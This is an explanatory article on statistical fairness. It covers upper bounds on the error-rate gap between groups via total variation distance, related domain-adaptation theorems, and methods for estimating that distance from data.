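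Suppose the three cells represent loan applicants, label 1 means a person would repay, and the lender approves only applicants for whom the classifier predicts 1. The lender then sees outcomes only in the third cell, where 20% of borrowers in each group default, so it measures a gap of zero. The true gap is 0.03 in the original example and 0.12 if the label rule differs in the middle cell. In the second case, 70% of group 1's applicants in the middle cell would have repaid, but the lender rejects them all and never records these errors.

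## Deriving the bound from the total variation distance

If two groups have the same label rule, feature shift accounts for the whole error gap, and the total variation distance is an upper limit on it:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ TV(P_0, P_1)

This limit applies to every group-blind classifier, regardless of training method. Computing the limit requires only the features of both groups, not labels or predictions. Checking that the groups share a label rule is harder because it requires labels.

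### The proof with a shared label rule

Suppose the features determine the label, so that r(x) is always 0 or 1. The classifier is then either right about everyone with features x or wrong about all of them. Let A be the set of feature values where it is wrong. Group g's error rate is the probability P_g(A), so the error gap is |P_0(A) − P_1(A)|. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so the gap cannot exceed it. Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, illustrates this case with a single region where the classifier and the true rule disagree.

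If the features leave the label uncertain, the classifier can be right about some people with features x and wrong about others, so the pointwise error e(x) can be any number from 0 to 1. Neither the label rule nor the prediction depends on the group, which means that one function e serves both groups:

Err_0 − Err_1 = Σ e(x) [P_0(x) − P_1(x)]

The bracket is positive at feature values that are more common in group 0 and negative at those more common in group 1. The sum is therefore largest when e(x) is 1 at every value more common in group 0 and 0 everywhere else. It then equals group 0's excess probability on those values, which is the total variation distance. The opposite choice of e gives the negative of this distance, and every other choice gives a value in between. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

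The argument requires only that e lie between 0 and 1. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, states the general fact that the averages of any such function under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions.

A common shortcut gives a bound twice as large as necessary. Mohri's version replaces every term of the sum by its absolute value, which leads to Σ |P_0(x) − P_1(x)|, or twice the total variation distance. This ignores that the differences P_0(x) − P_1(x) sum to zero, so the positive and negative terms cancel for a classifier that errs everywhere. Mohri allows any loss between 0 and some maximum M, and for such a loss the sharper argument gives a limit of M × TV.

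In the three-cell example, the total variation distance is 0.30 and the gap is 0.03. The limit of 0.30 also applies to any group-blind classifier on those cells, including one that predicts 0 for everyone. That classifier misclassifies exactly the people with positive labels, so its error rates are the base rates, 0.33 and 0.54, and its gap is 0.21. Since the bound covers this classifier, the base rates of two groups with the same label rule cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the groups.

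### Why the limit cannot be lower

Suppose the shares in the three cells stay the same, but everyone in cells 1 and 3 has label 1 and everyone in cell 2 has label 0. The classifier still predicts 0, 0 and 1, so it misclassifies everyone in cell 1 and no one else. Its error rates are therefore 0.5 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, and the gap of 0.30 equals the total variation distance.

The same construction works for any two feature distributions and any group-blind classifier. It uses the event whose probability differs most between the groups. In both groups, the true label is set to the opposite of the prediction inside this event and to the prediction itself outside it, so the gap in error rates equals the total variation distance. Someone who has the classifier and both groups' features, but no labels, therefore cannot rule out a gap that large.

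A smaller upper limit on the gap requires further knowledge, such as how uncertain the labels are. Under the example's original label rule, no classifier on the three cells can have a gap above 0.21.

### What happens without the assumptions

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of features, but every member of group 0 has label 1 and every member of group 1 has label 0. The total variation distance between the feature distributions is 0. A classifier that predicts 1 for everyone is always right about group 0 and always wrong about group 1, so the gap in error rates is 1.

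Developers can create this situation by accident. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two populations and a single numerical feature. In one population the feature is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. In the other it is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either population.

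If we now add 1 to the feature in the first population and subtract 1 in the second, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the total variation distance falls from 1 to 0. But each point now has opposite labels in the two populations, so any classifier is wrong there about exactly one of them. Its two error rates therefore always sum to 1, which means that removing the feature shift has made it impossible to classify both populations well.

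The assumption of a shared label rule thus depends on which features the analyst uses. Suppose the three cells are low, middle and high results on a blood test, and a developer merges low and high into one category, "abnormal". In both groups 70% of people have an abnormal result, so the total variation distance is 0. But group 0's abnormal results are mostly low and group 1's are mostly high, so the chance of a positive label given an abnormal result is 0.3 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, even though the groups had the same label rule on the original cells.

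A classifier that predicts 0 for everyone still has an error rate gap of 0.21, so the distance of 0 on the merged results does not bound the gap. The distance of 0.30 on the original results still does, because any classifier that uses the merged results is also a classifier on the original results. An analyst should therefore compute the distance on features detailed enough for the groups to share a label rule.

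The other assumption is that the classifier is group-blind. A classifier that uses the group as an input can treat people with the same features differently. If both groups have the same feature distribution and the same deterministic rule for labels, it could predict every label correctly for group 0 and incorrectly for group 1. The error rates would then differ by 1 even though the total variation distance is 0. Counting the group as a feature makes the inequality hold again, but the bound is then useless because the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1.

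In practice, classifiers that use the group usually change few of their predictions because of it. If the groups share a label rule, the bound holds if the analyst adds to TV(P_0, P_1) the share of people whose prediction would change if their recorded group changed and their other features stayed the same. The analyst can compute this share in each group and use the smaller one.

### Bounds for different label rules

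When the label rules differ, the limit needs an extra term for the difference:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ TV(P_0, P_1) + min( Σ P_0(x) |r_0(x) − r_1(x)| , Σ P_1(x) |r_0(x) − r_1(x)| )

The proof starts from the exact identity that splits the difference in error into a contribution from feature shift and one from the label rules. The feature-shift sum uses a single group's pointwise errors, so the argument above bounds it by the total variation distance. In the label-rule sum, the pointwise errors at x are r_0(x) and r_1(x) if the classifier predicts 0, or 1 − r_0(x) and 1 − r_1(x) if it predicts 1. Either way, they differ by |r_0(x) − r_1(x)|. One version of the identity averages this difference over group 0's features, and the other averages it over group 1's. Both resulting bounds are valid, so the analyst can use the smaller.

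In the earlier version of the example, where group 1's chance of a positive label in the third cell is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the gap is 0.18. The label rules differ on average by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 over group 0 and by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 over group 1. The limit uses the smaller average, so it is 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36.

Another approach needs no separate treatment of label rules. Let J_g be the joint distribution of features and labels in group g, which gives a probability to each pair (x, y). A group-blind classifier makes a mistake on exactly those pairs where h(x) ≠ y. This set of pairs is the same for both groups, so it is an event, and the groups' error rates are its probabilities under J_0 and J_1. By the definition of total variation distance,

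|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ TV(J_0, J_1)

If the groups share a label rule, TV(J_0, J_1) equals TV(P_0, P_1). Otherwise it is at least TV(P_0, P_1) and at most the limit with the extra label-rule term, though it can be smaller than that limit. With the changed label rule in the third cell, for example, the limit is 0.36 but the joint distance is 0.30. Group 1 has the larger share of both positives and negatives in that cell, so its total surplus there remains 0.30.

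The total variation distance between the groups' joint distributions is at least the difference in their base rates, because "the label is 1" is also an event. No transformation of the features can change that difference. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, face the same constraint when the outcome is a number and the error is a mean squared error. Their bound on the error gap has one term for the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions and another for how far the groups' average predictions differ among people with the same true outcome. The dataset fixes the outcome distributions, so their training method tries to reduce the second term. It looks for a representation such that a second model, given both the representation and the true outcome, can tell the groups apart no better than it could from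 the outcome alone.

The limits that combine base rates with error rates also use labels, but they don't use a distance between features. *Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness Guarantees in Equitable Deep Learning* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2024) adds another such limit, which is about 0.63 in the original three-cell example. Anyone who has the rates these limits require can calculate the gap directly. The distance between joint distributions also requires labels from both groups, but it limits the gap of every group-blind classifier, including those not yet built.

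### Zhao and Gordon's Error Decomposition Theorem

The best-known fairness version of the bound compares the groups' optimal decisions instead of their label rules. Group g's noise n_g, here unweighted, is the error rate of its optimal decision function h*_g, which always predicts the more likely label. The Error Decomposition Theorem, which Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove for any group-blind classifier h, is

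|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ n_0 + n_1 + TV(P_0, P_1) + min( d_0(h*_0, h*_1) , d_1(h*_0, h*_1) )

Here d_g(h, h′) is the share of group g for whom two decision functions h and h′ disagree.

The proof begins by replacing each group's true labels with its optimal decisions, h*_g. For a given person, "h is wrong" and "h disagrees with h*_g" can differ only if h*_g is wrong. This happens for a share n_g of the group, so Err_g is within n_g of d_g(h, h*_g). Replacing the labels in both groups therefore changes the difference between their error rates by at most n_0 + n_1.

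It remains to limit the difference between d_0(h, h*_0) and d_1(h, h*_1), in which both the group and the optimal decision function change. Zhao and Gordon add and subtract d_0(h, h*_1) so that only one of them changes at a time:

- Within group 0, replacing h*_0 with h*_1 changes the rate of disagreement with h by at most d_0(h*_0, h*_1), because only people for whom the two optimal decisions differ can affect it.
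- The quantities d_0(h, h*_1) and d_1(h, h*_1) are the probabilities of one event, "h disagrees with h*_1", in the two groups. They differ by at most TV(P_0, P_1).

Adding and subtracting d_1(h, h*_0) instead leads to d_1(h*_0, h*_1), and the theorem takes the smaller of the two disagreements.

In the original three-cell example, the classifier already makes the optimal decision in every cell, so the error rates of 0.21 and 0.24 come entirely from label noise. The theorem gives a limit of 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.75, while the direct proof gives 0.30. The theorem's noise terms allow for a worst case in which replacing the labels raises one group's error rate by the full amount of its noise and lowers the other's by the full amount of its own. When the groups share a label rule, the noise at each feature value is the same for both. The direct proof never replaces the labels, so e(x) still includes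 the noise, and the total variation distance already accounts for any difference caused by one group having more members at noisy values.

The theorem needs a noise term because optimal decisions depend only on which label is more likely. Suppose two groups have identical features, and the chance of a positive label is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 0.49 for everyone in group 1. The optimal decision is 0 in both groups, so the disagreement and the total variation distance are both 0. But a classifier that predicts 0 for everyone has an error gap of 0.49. The theorem still holds because its bound includes group 1's noise of 0.49. The bound that compares label rules has no noise term, but it includes the same 0.49 as the difference between r_0 and r_1.

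The table compares the limits for four versions of the example. The total variation distance of the features alone is a valid limit only in the first row, where the groups share a label rule. In the third row, either label is optimal for group 1 in the third cell, and the calculation uses label 1.

| Version | Error gap | TV of features | TV plus label-rule difference | TV of features and labels jointly | Error Decomposition Theorem |
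|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Group 1's label rule is 0.7 in the middle cell | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Group 1's label rule is 0.5 in the third cell | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Low and high results merged, prediction always 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.43 |

An error gap cannot exceed 1, so the theorem's bound adds no information in two of the four cases. It can be lower than the bound that uses the label-rule difference, for example when each group's labels are noisy mainly where that group has few members. But the joint distance, TV(J_0, J_1), is never larger than either bound. Replacing a group's labels with its optimal decisions moves the joint distribution by a total variation distance of exactly n_g, so the steps that prove the theorem also bound TV(J_0, J_1).

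Zhao and Gordon use the theorem to argue that, in a noiseless setting where the optimal decision functions are close, representations with the same distribution in both groups help achieve accuracy parity. With noisy labels, the theorem still allows a gap of n_0 + n_1 when the total variation distance is 0. If the groups share a label rule, which is a stronger condition, a distance of 0 guarantees exact parity. Either condition has to hold on the representation itself, and the merged blood test results show how it can fail there.

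### The older bound in domain adaptation

The same structure appeared earlier in research on domain adaptation, which studies classifiers that developers train on one population, the source, and use on another, the target. A typical case is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and must then work for a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

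target error ≤ source error + 2 TV(P_S, P_T) + min( Σ P_S(x) |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| , Σ P_T(x) |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| )

where S and T stand for source and target, and f_S and f_T are the two label rules. Treating group 0 as the source and group 1 as the target, and then the other way round, turns this into a limit on the error gap.

Ben-David and colleagues let the label rules take fractional values, so Zhao and Gordon's noise terms do not appear here. They define the error at x as |h(x) − f(x)|, which equals the pointwise error e(x). Their result is therefore the general bound with the label-rule difference, except for the factor of two, which comes from taking absolute values term by term, as in Mohri's version. In *Lecture 2*, Feng and Tian (2024) restate the result with the plain total variation distance and give a short proof for the case where the features determine the labels.

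"Covariate shift" means that the label rule is shared but the feature distributions differ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that the label-rule term is then zero, so if the feature distributions are close, a classifier with a small source error also has a small target error. Their theorem replaces the total variation distance with a smaller distance, defined using only the events on which classifiers of a given type can disagree. Ben-David and colleagues had already made a similar change, because the total variation distance is hard to estimate from samples and depends on events that no classifier under consideration could produce.

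Later work extended the idea to many other distances. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen families of results, most of which add some measure of distance to the source error. Most also contain a term that developers cannot estimate in the usual setting, where the target population has few labels or none. In the best-known bound, this term is the combined error of the best single classifier for both populations, and Feng and Tian note that estimating it requires labelled data. But an evaluator who measures an error gap has labels from both groups and can use them to check whether the label rules differ.

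### Selection rates and separate error types

The total variation distance also limits how differently a classifier selects people from two groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members for whom the classifier predicts 1, and demographic parity requires both groups to have the same rate. For a group-blind classifier, "h(x) = 1" is an event in the features, so the selection rates differ by at most TV(P_0, P_1). This bound holds for any label rules because selection rates don't depend on true labels. In the three-cell example, the classifier selects only people in the third cell, which contains 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The selection rates therefore differ by 0.30, which equals the total variation distance, while the error rates differ by only 0.03.

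Zhao and Gordon state this limit for classifiers that use a representation. Transforming the features in the same way for both groups cannot increase the total variation distance, so using a representation cannot loosen the limit on selection rates. It may loosen the limit on errors, though, because the groups may share a label rule on the original features but not on the representation.

Bian extends the selection-rate limit to scores between 0 and 1 and to classifiers that use group membership as an input. The difference in average score is at most TV(P_0, P_1) plus the average amount by which a person's score would change if only their recorded group changed. As in the bounds on error, the average change can be taken over either group's features, whichever gives the smaller bound.

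Bounding the gap in false negative rates requires a different distance. Suppose a disease affects 10% of each group and healthy people look the same in both. All patients in group 0 have one form of the disease, all patients in group 1 have another, and the classifier recognises only the form found in group 0. The groups share a label rule, and the total variation distance between them is 0.10. The error rates are 0 and 0.10, so their gap equals the bound, but the false negative rates are 0 and 1.

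The difference in false negative rates is at most the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions among people with positive labels, which is 1 in this case. The corresponding distance among people with negative labels limits the difference in false positive rates. Neither limit requires the groups to share a label rule, because each involves only people with the same true label.

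## Estimating the total variation distance from data

Analysts rarely know the groups' feature distributions exactly, so they estimate TV(P_0, P_1) from a sample. The most common approach is to train a model to predict a person's group from their features, because the total variation distance is a simple function of how well the best possible model could do this.

### Distance as predictability of the group

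A group predictor is a rule that guesses whether a person belongs to group 0 or group 1. Its balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of group 0 and the share of group 1 that it guesses correctly. Let A be the set of feature values for which it guesses group 1. It is then right about a share P_1(A) of group 1 and a share 1 − P_0(A) of group 0, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 − P_0(A) + P_1(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P_1(A) − P_0(A)]

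The largest value that P_1(A) − P_0(A) can take is the total variation distance. The best achievable balanced accuracy b is therefore ½ + ½ × TV, which gives

TV(P_0, P_1) = 2b − 1

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the same relation for the lowest balanced error rate, which is (1 − TV)/2.

The best predictor guesses whichever group has the larger share of its members at a person's feature values. In the three-cell example, it guesses group 0 in the first cell and group 1 in the third. Both groups have 30% of their members in the middle cell, so either guess works equally well there. If it guesses group 0 there, it correctly classifies 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.65, and 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, the distance calculated earlier.

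Choosing a predictor for its ordinary accuracy can underestimate the distance when one group is larger. If group 0 makes up 80% of the population, it also makes up 62% of the people in the third cell, so the most accurate predictor guesses group 0 for everyone. It is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which would suggest a distance of 0. Analysts can avoid this by giving the two groups equal total weight in training, or by guessing group 1 whenever its predicted probability exceeds its share of the population (here 0.2) rather than 0.5.

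### A lower bound from any predictor

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Split the people in each group at random into a training sample and a test sample.
2. Train a group predictor on the training sample, using any method, and fix all its settings.
3. Find the shares a_0 and a_1 of the two groups that it guesses correctly in the test sample. The estimate is a_0 + a_1 − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.
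4. Subtract a margin for sampling error.

Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give a formula for the last step. With n_0 and n_1 people in the test sample, TV is at least

a_0 + a_1 − 1 − 1.645 × √[ a_0(1 − a_0)/n_0 + a_1(1 − a_1)/n_1 ]

with about 95% confidence. Suppose a test sample of 1,000 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1 reproduces the rates of 0.80 and 0.50. The estimate is 0.30 and the margin is 0.06, so the distance is at least 0.24. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so the same margin applies to three cells and to a photograph.

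The same steps give lower bounds on the other distances that limit error gaps. If the predictor also receives the true label, the bound is on the joint distance TV(J_0, J_1). If both samples contain only people with positive labels, the bound is on the distance that limits the gap in false negative rates.

A poor choice of cutoff can hide a small difference. Michel and Näf simulated two groups with 12 features that were identical except that 1% of one group came from a shifted distribution, so the true distance was just under 0.01. A random forest with the usual cutoff of 0.5 classified about half of each group correctly and detected no difference (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned 75 of 10,000 people to the second group correctly and 13 of 10,000 wrongly, which is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.0009). Trying many cutoffs on the test sample and keeping the best would exaggerate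 the distance, so Michel and Näf also derive a larger margin that accounts for this search.

### Why a weak predictor proves little

Every predictor's true balanced accuracy is at most b, so the procedure can only give a lower bound on the distance. Bounding the error gap requires an upper bound on the distance. If a predictor does no better than chance, the groups may have the same feature distribution, or they may differ in a way the predictor doesn't detect.

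Research on fair representations has produced clear examples of such misses. In adversarial training, developers train an encoder, which computes the representation, against a group predictor called the adversary, until the adversary can no longer identify the group. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested three such methods on the Adult dataset, with sex as the group. The tests first used adversaries of the type used in training, then larger networks or adversaries that applied simple preprocessing to the representation.

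| Training method | Balanced accuracy, same type of adversary | Implied distance | Balanced accuracy, other adversary | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | at least 0 | 85.2% | at least 0.70 |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | at least 0.44 | 84.6% | at least 0.69 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | at least 0.33 | 74.5% | at least 0.49 |

The MaxEnt-ARL representation seemed to have removed all information about sex, but a different, stronger adversary could recover it for most people. A larger test sample would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the weaker adversary's accuracy.

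Some published guarantees have the same limitation. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) derives a high-confidence upper bound on the difference in selection rates. The derivation assumes an optimal adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained model. The stated confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that a better adversary exists.

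If a predictor shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.8, the bound can't guarantee an error gap below 0.8, so the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate. A group-blind classifier already in use provides a lower bound without training a new predictor, because the difference between its selection rates for the two groups can't exceed the distance.

### Counting people in cells

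When the features take only a few values, an analyst can count the people from each group in each cell and put the observed shares into the formula ½ × Σ |P_0(x) − P_1(x)|. This plug-in estimate is too high on average, because the absolute values prevent chance differences in opposite directions from cancelling out.

For example, suppose two groups are identical, each split evenly between two cells, and the sample contains one person from each group. Half the time both people are in the same cell and the estimate is 0; otherwise it is 1. The average estimate is therefore 0.5, although the true distance is 0.

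Larger samples have the same problem if there are many cells. With 100 equally likely cells and 50 people from each of two identical groups, the average estimate is about 0.67. With 5,000 people from each group, it is still about 0.08. When there are many people per cell, the average for identical groups is roughly √(S/πn), where S is the number of cells and n is the number of people from each group. With 100 cells, reducing the average to 0.01 would take about 320,000 people from each group.

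The bias arises because the method uses the same people both to decide which group is more common in a cell and to measure by how much. If the analyst decides on one half of the sample and measures on the other, the assignment of cells to groups becomes an ordinary predictor of group membership, and the average estimate for identical groups is 0. However, the result is again only a lower bound, and if the first half has few people per cell, the analyst will often assign cells to the wrong group.

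*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that with n people and S cells, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate is on the order of √(S/n), so the plug-in estimate needs far more people than cells. The paper also constructs an estimator that does about as well with n people as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n people. Even the best methods need more than about S/ln S people.

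The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five levels each define almost 9.8 million cells, for which S/ln S is about 600,000. Merging levels reduces the number of cells but can hide real differences between the groups.

### Density models and nearest neighbours

Another approach is to fit a model of each group's feature distribution and calculate the distance between the two models. In the simplest case, there is only one feature, and it is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. If the means differ by d standard deviations, the distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A difference of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.20, one standard deviation gives 0.38, and two give 0.68.

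The accuracy of the calculated distance depends on how well the models fit. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each fitted distribution is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the calculation underestimates the distance by at most ε. But checking that condition means estimating another total variation distance, and they acknowledge that the exact error is often impossible to compute. As an indirect test, they trained adversaries on real data and found that the limits calculated from the models held in practice.

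Fitting the models is harder than estimating the distance from them. The formula implies that, if both distributions were known, about 3,500 random draws from each would be enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

Assumptions about the distributions can also reduce the data a group predictor needs. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, study groups whose features are jointly normal. The best predictor then depends only on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 coefficients for p features, or 66 for ten features and 5,151 for a hundred. The estimation error depends on the ratio of this number to the sample size, so the data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. If the features are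 not normal, the predictor may miss other kinds of differences between the groups, and the estimate is again only a lower bound.

Tao and colleagues also find that the distance is easier to estimate when the groups are further apart. A predictor's mistakes worsen the estimate only for people whom it could have classified better than chance, and the errors come mainly from people near the boundary between the groups, who are few when the groups are well separated.

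Nearest-neighbour methods avoid choosing a form for the distributions. The simplest one guesses that a person belongs to the same group as the most similar other person in a sample with equal numbers from each group. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 how its error rate e relates to the lowest achievable error in very large samples. In terms of total variation, their result is

1 − 2e ≤ TV(P_0, P_1) ≤ √(1 − 2e)

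In the three-cell example, a person's nearest neighbour is anyone else in the same cell, e is about 0.436, and the true distance of 0.30 lies between the limits of 0.13 and 0.36. Unlike an ordinary predictor, this method gives an upper limit, but only if the sample is large enough for the nearest neighbour to be very similar. With many features, even the nearest neighbour in a large dataset can be quite different, so the upper limit may be wrong.

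### What an upper bound requires

No method can give a useful upper bound on the total variation distance for every possible distribution. Suppose the features are so detailed that no two people in the sample have the same values. The two groups may have the same distribution, so that the distance is 0, or they may have no possible values in common, so that the distance is 1. If the two groups' values in the second case are mixed together without any pattern, the samples look the same as in the first.

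Jiao and colleagues cite a formal version of this result. For any sample size and any method of estimating the lowest achievable error, there are distributions for which the method is wrong by almost ¼ on average. The total variation distance is 1 minus twice the lowest achievable error, so an estimate of the distance can be wrong by almost ½ on average. Always answering 0.5, whatever the data, has about the same worst-case error.

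The usual solution is to restrict the features to a limited number of cells. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to sort people into cells and gives a classifier only the cell. Within each cell, it calculates an upper confidence limit on how well anyone could guess the group. It then averages these limits over a separate sample and adds a margin. This gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence overall, on the total variation distance between the groups' distributions over the cells, with no assumption about the original features.

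One of their tests used Health, a dataset of patients' medical records, and grouped patients by age. For one set of cells, the upper bound was 0.39, and a neural network trained on the cells had selection rates that differed by 0.26. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers, half of them to maximize this difference, and it stayed below 0.39 for all of them. The bounds were tighter on a nationwide US income dataset than on its California subset, as expected with more data.

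A bound calculated from cells applies only to classifiers that use the cells as input. A classifier that uses the original features can have a larger gap between groups, because sorting people into cells discards information about their group. The bound is also more reliable for gaps in selection rates than for gaps in error rates, because the groups' label rules may differ within a cell, as with the merged blood test results.

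### Distances in fairness datasets

Published figures often describe one feature at a time. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) gives distances for five numerical features in the Adult dataset, after grouping the values of each feature except education into five levels.

| Feature | Black and white people | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly working hours | 0.12 | 0.18 |
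| Education | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Capital gains | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Capital losses | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the COMPAS data, the same paper compares white defendants with all others. The largest distances are 0.14, for being over 45, and 0.13, for the number of prior offences. The smallest is 0.02, for one of the counts of juvenile offences.

The distance for all features together is at least as large as the largest of these single-feature distances and may be much larger, so the bound may not be useful even though these distances are small. For example, 16 independent normal features that each have a distance of 0.20 have a joint distance of 0.68, and 64 such features have a joint distance of 0.95. A classifier that uses all the features could exploit all of these differences, so the bound on its error gap requires the joint distance.

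On the Adult dataset, Balunović and colleagues' adversary identified sex from the MaxEnt-ARL representation with a balanced accuracy of 85%, so the distance between men and women on that representation is at least 0.70. Transforming both groups' features in the same way cannot increase the distance, so if the encoder did not receive sex as an input, the distance on the original features must also be at least 0.70. No numerical feature in the table comes close to that, but Adult also records relationship status, with categories that include "husband" and "wife".

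For the Health dataset, Balunović and colleagues report that their method reduced the distance between groups from 0.99 to 0.31. The method encodes each group with a separate function, which can move the groups apart as well as together, so a distance measured after encoding may not match the distance on the original features.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, estimate the distance between people with positive labels and people with negative labels, not between two racial groups. Their estimates are 0.55 for COMPAS, 0.65 for Adult and 0.61 for a dataset of law students. To obtain them, they train a small neural network to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two samples. These distances help to bound how accurate a classifier can be, but they give no direct information about the error gap between groups.

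### Medical images

Group membership is often much easier to predict from images, such as Ceccon and colleagues' chest X-rays, than from a short table of features. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other.

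An AUC is not a balanced accuracy, but it also implies a lower bound on the distance. If no cutoff on the score separates the groups by more than TV, the AUC can be at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Rearranging gives

TV(P_0, P_1) ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.91 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.58, and an AUC of 0.99 implies at least 0.86. The true distance is probably higher, since a better network might distinguish the groups more accurately.

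Counting the examples in each cell is infeasible for images with thousands of pixels, and density models are hard to verify. Neither is needed when the groups are this easy to tell apart, because a good predictor of group membership gives a lower bound close to 1, and the distance cannot exceed 1. Showing that the distance is small is much harder, because a better network may distinguish groups that another could not.

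## Where the bound is loose and what tightens it

In the three-cell example, the error gap is 0.03 but the total variation bound is 0.30, ten times as large. The Error Decomposition Theorem gives a bound of 0.75. If group 1's chance of a positive label in the middle cell is 0.7, the theorem's bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because an error gap can't exceed 1.

The bound can be just as loose on real data. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset and measured error rates of about 19.5% for men and 8% for women, a gap of 11.5 points. The total variation distance between men and women on Adult's features is probably at least 0.70, judging by how well Balunović and colleagues' adversary could identify sex. If so, the bound is at least six times the gap, even if men and women share a label rule.

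### Why the bound exceeds the gap

When both groups share a label rule, hardly any real classifier has a gap in error rates as large as the total variation distance. To reach it, a classifier would have to be wrong about everyone at the feature values more common in one group and right about everyone at those more common in the other.

The bound may be loose because the pointwise error varies little across feature values. If a classifier is wrong about 20% of people at every feature value, both groups have an error rate of 20%, however different their feature distributions are.

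Errors in different regions can also cancel. Suppose group 0 has 40% of its members in each of cells A and B and 10% in each of C and D, while group 1 has 10% in each of A and B and 40% in each of C and D. The total variation distance is 0.60. If the classifier is always right in A and C and wrong half the time in B and D, both groups have an error rate of 0.25, because group 0's extra errors in B offset group 1's extra errors in D.

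Sometimes the groups differ mainly where the error rate is nearly constant. In the three-cell example, the groups' shares differ only in the outer cells, where the error rates are 0.1 and 0.2. The classifier errs most in the middle cell, where the shares are equal.

Finally, the bound covers every group-blind classifier and every shared label rule, not just the ones at hand. An analyst who knows the label rule can separate these two sources of slack. Where a positive label has probability r(x), a classifier is wrong with probability r(x) or 1 − r(x), so its pointwise error can be 0 or 1 only if the label is certain. Choosing the worse prediction wherever group 0 is more common and the better one wherever group 1 is more common gives the largest possible gap:

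largest gap of any classifier = TV(P_0, P_1) − Σ min(r(x), 1 − r(x)) × |P_0(x) − P_1(x)|

In the example this is 0.30 − (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.21, and the classifier that predicts 0 for everyone has exactly that gap. Uncertain labels therefore account for 0.09 of the 0.27 difference between the bound and the actual gap. The other 0.18 arises because the classifier in use is much better than the worst one. The formula also implies that if nobody can predict the label with more than 80% accuracy at any feature value, no classifier's gap can exceed 0.6 × TV.

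### Irrelevant features

Adding features can only increase the total variation distance, even if the new features have nothing to do with the label. Suppose every feature is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, and the group means differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give the general version of the formula for one normal feature. With k independent features it becomes

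TV(P_0, P_1) = 2Φ(0.1 × √k) − 1

The table compares this with the distance when every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 and all the means differ in the same direction.

| Number of features | TV, independent features | TV, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

With 400 independent features, a predictor that sums them identifies the group of almost 98% of people, although each feature alone is nearly useless for this. But if the label and the classifier both depend only on the first feature, the pointwise error does too, so the gap in error rates is at most 0.08, however much the groups differ on the other 399.

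Correlated features often repeat the same information about the group, which is why the distance in the last column stops growing. Correlation can also increase the distance. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and their means differ between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations in opposite directions, the distance is about 0.35, compared with 0.11 for two independent features.

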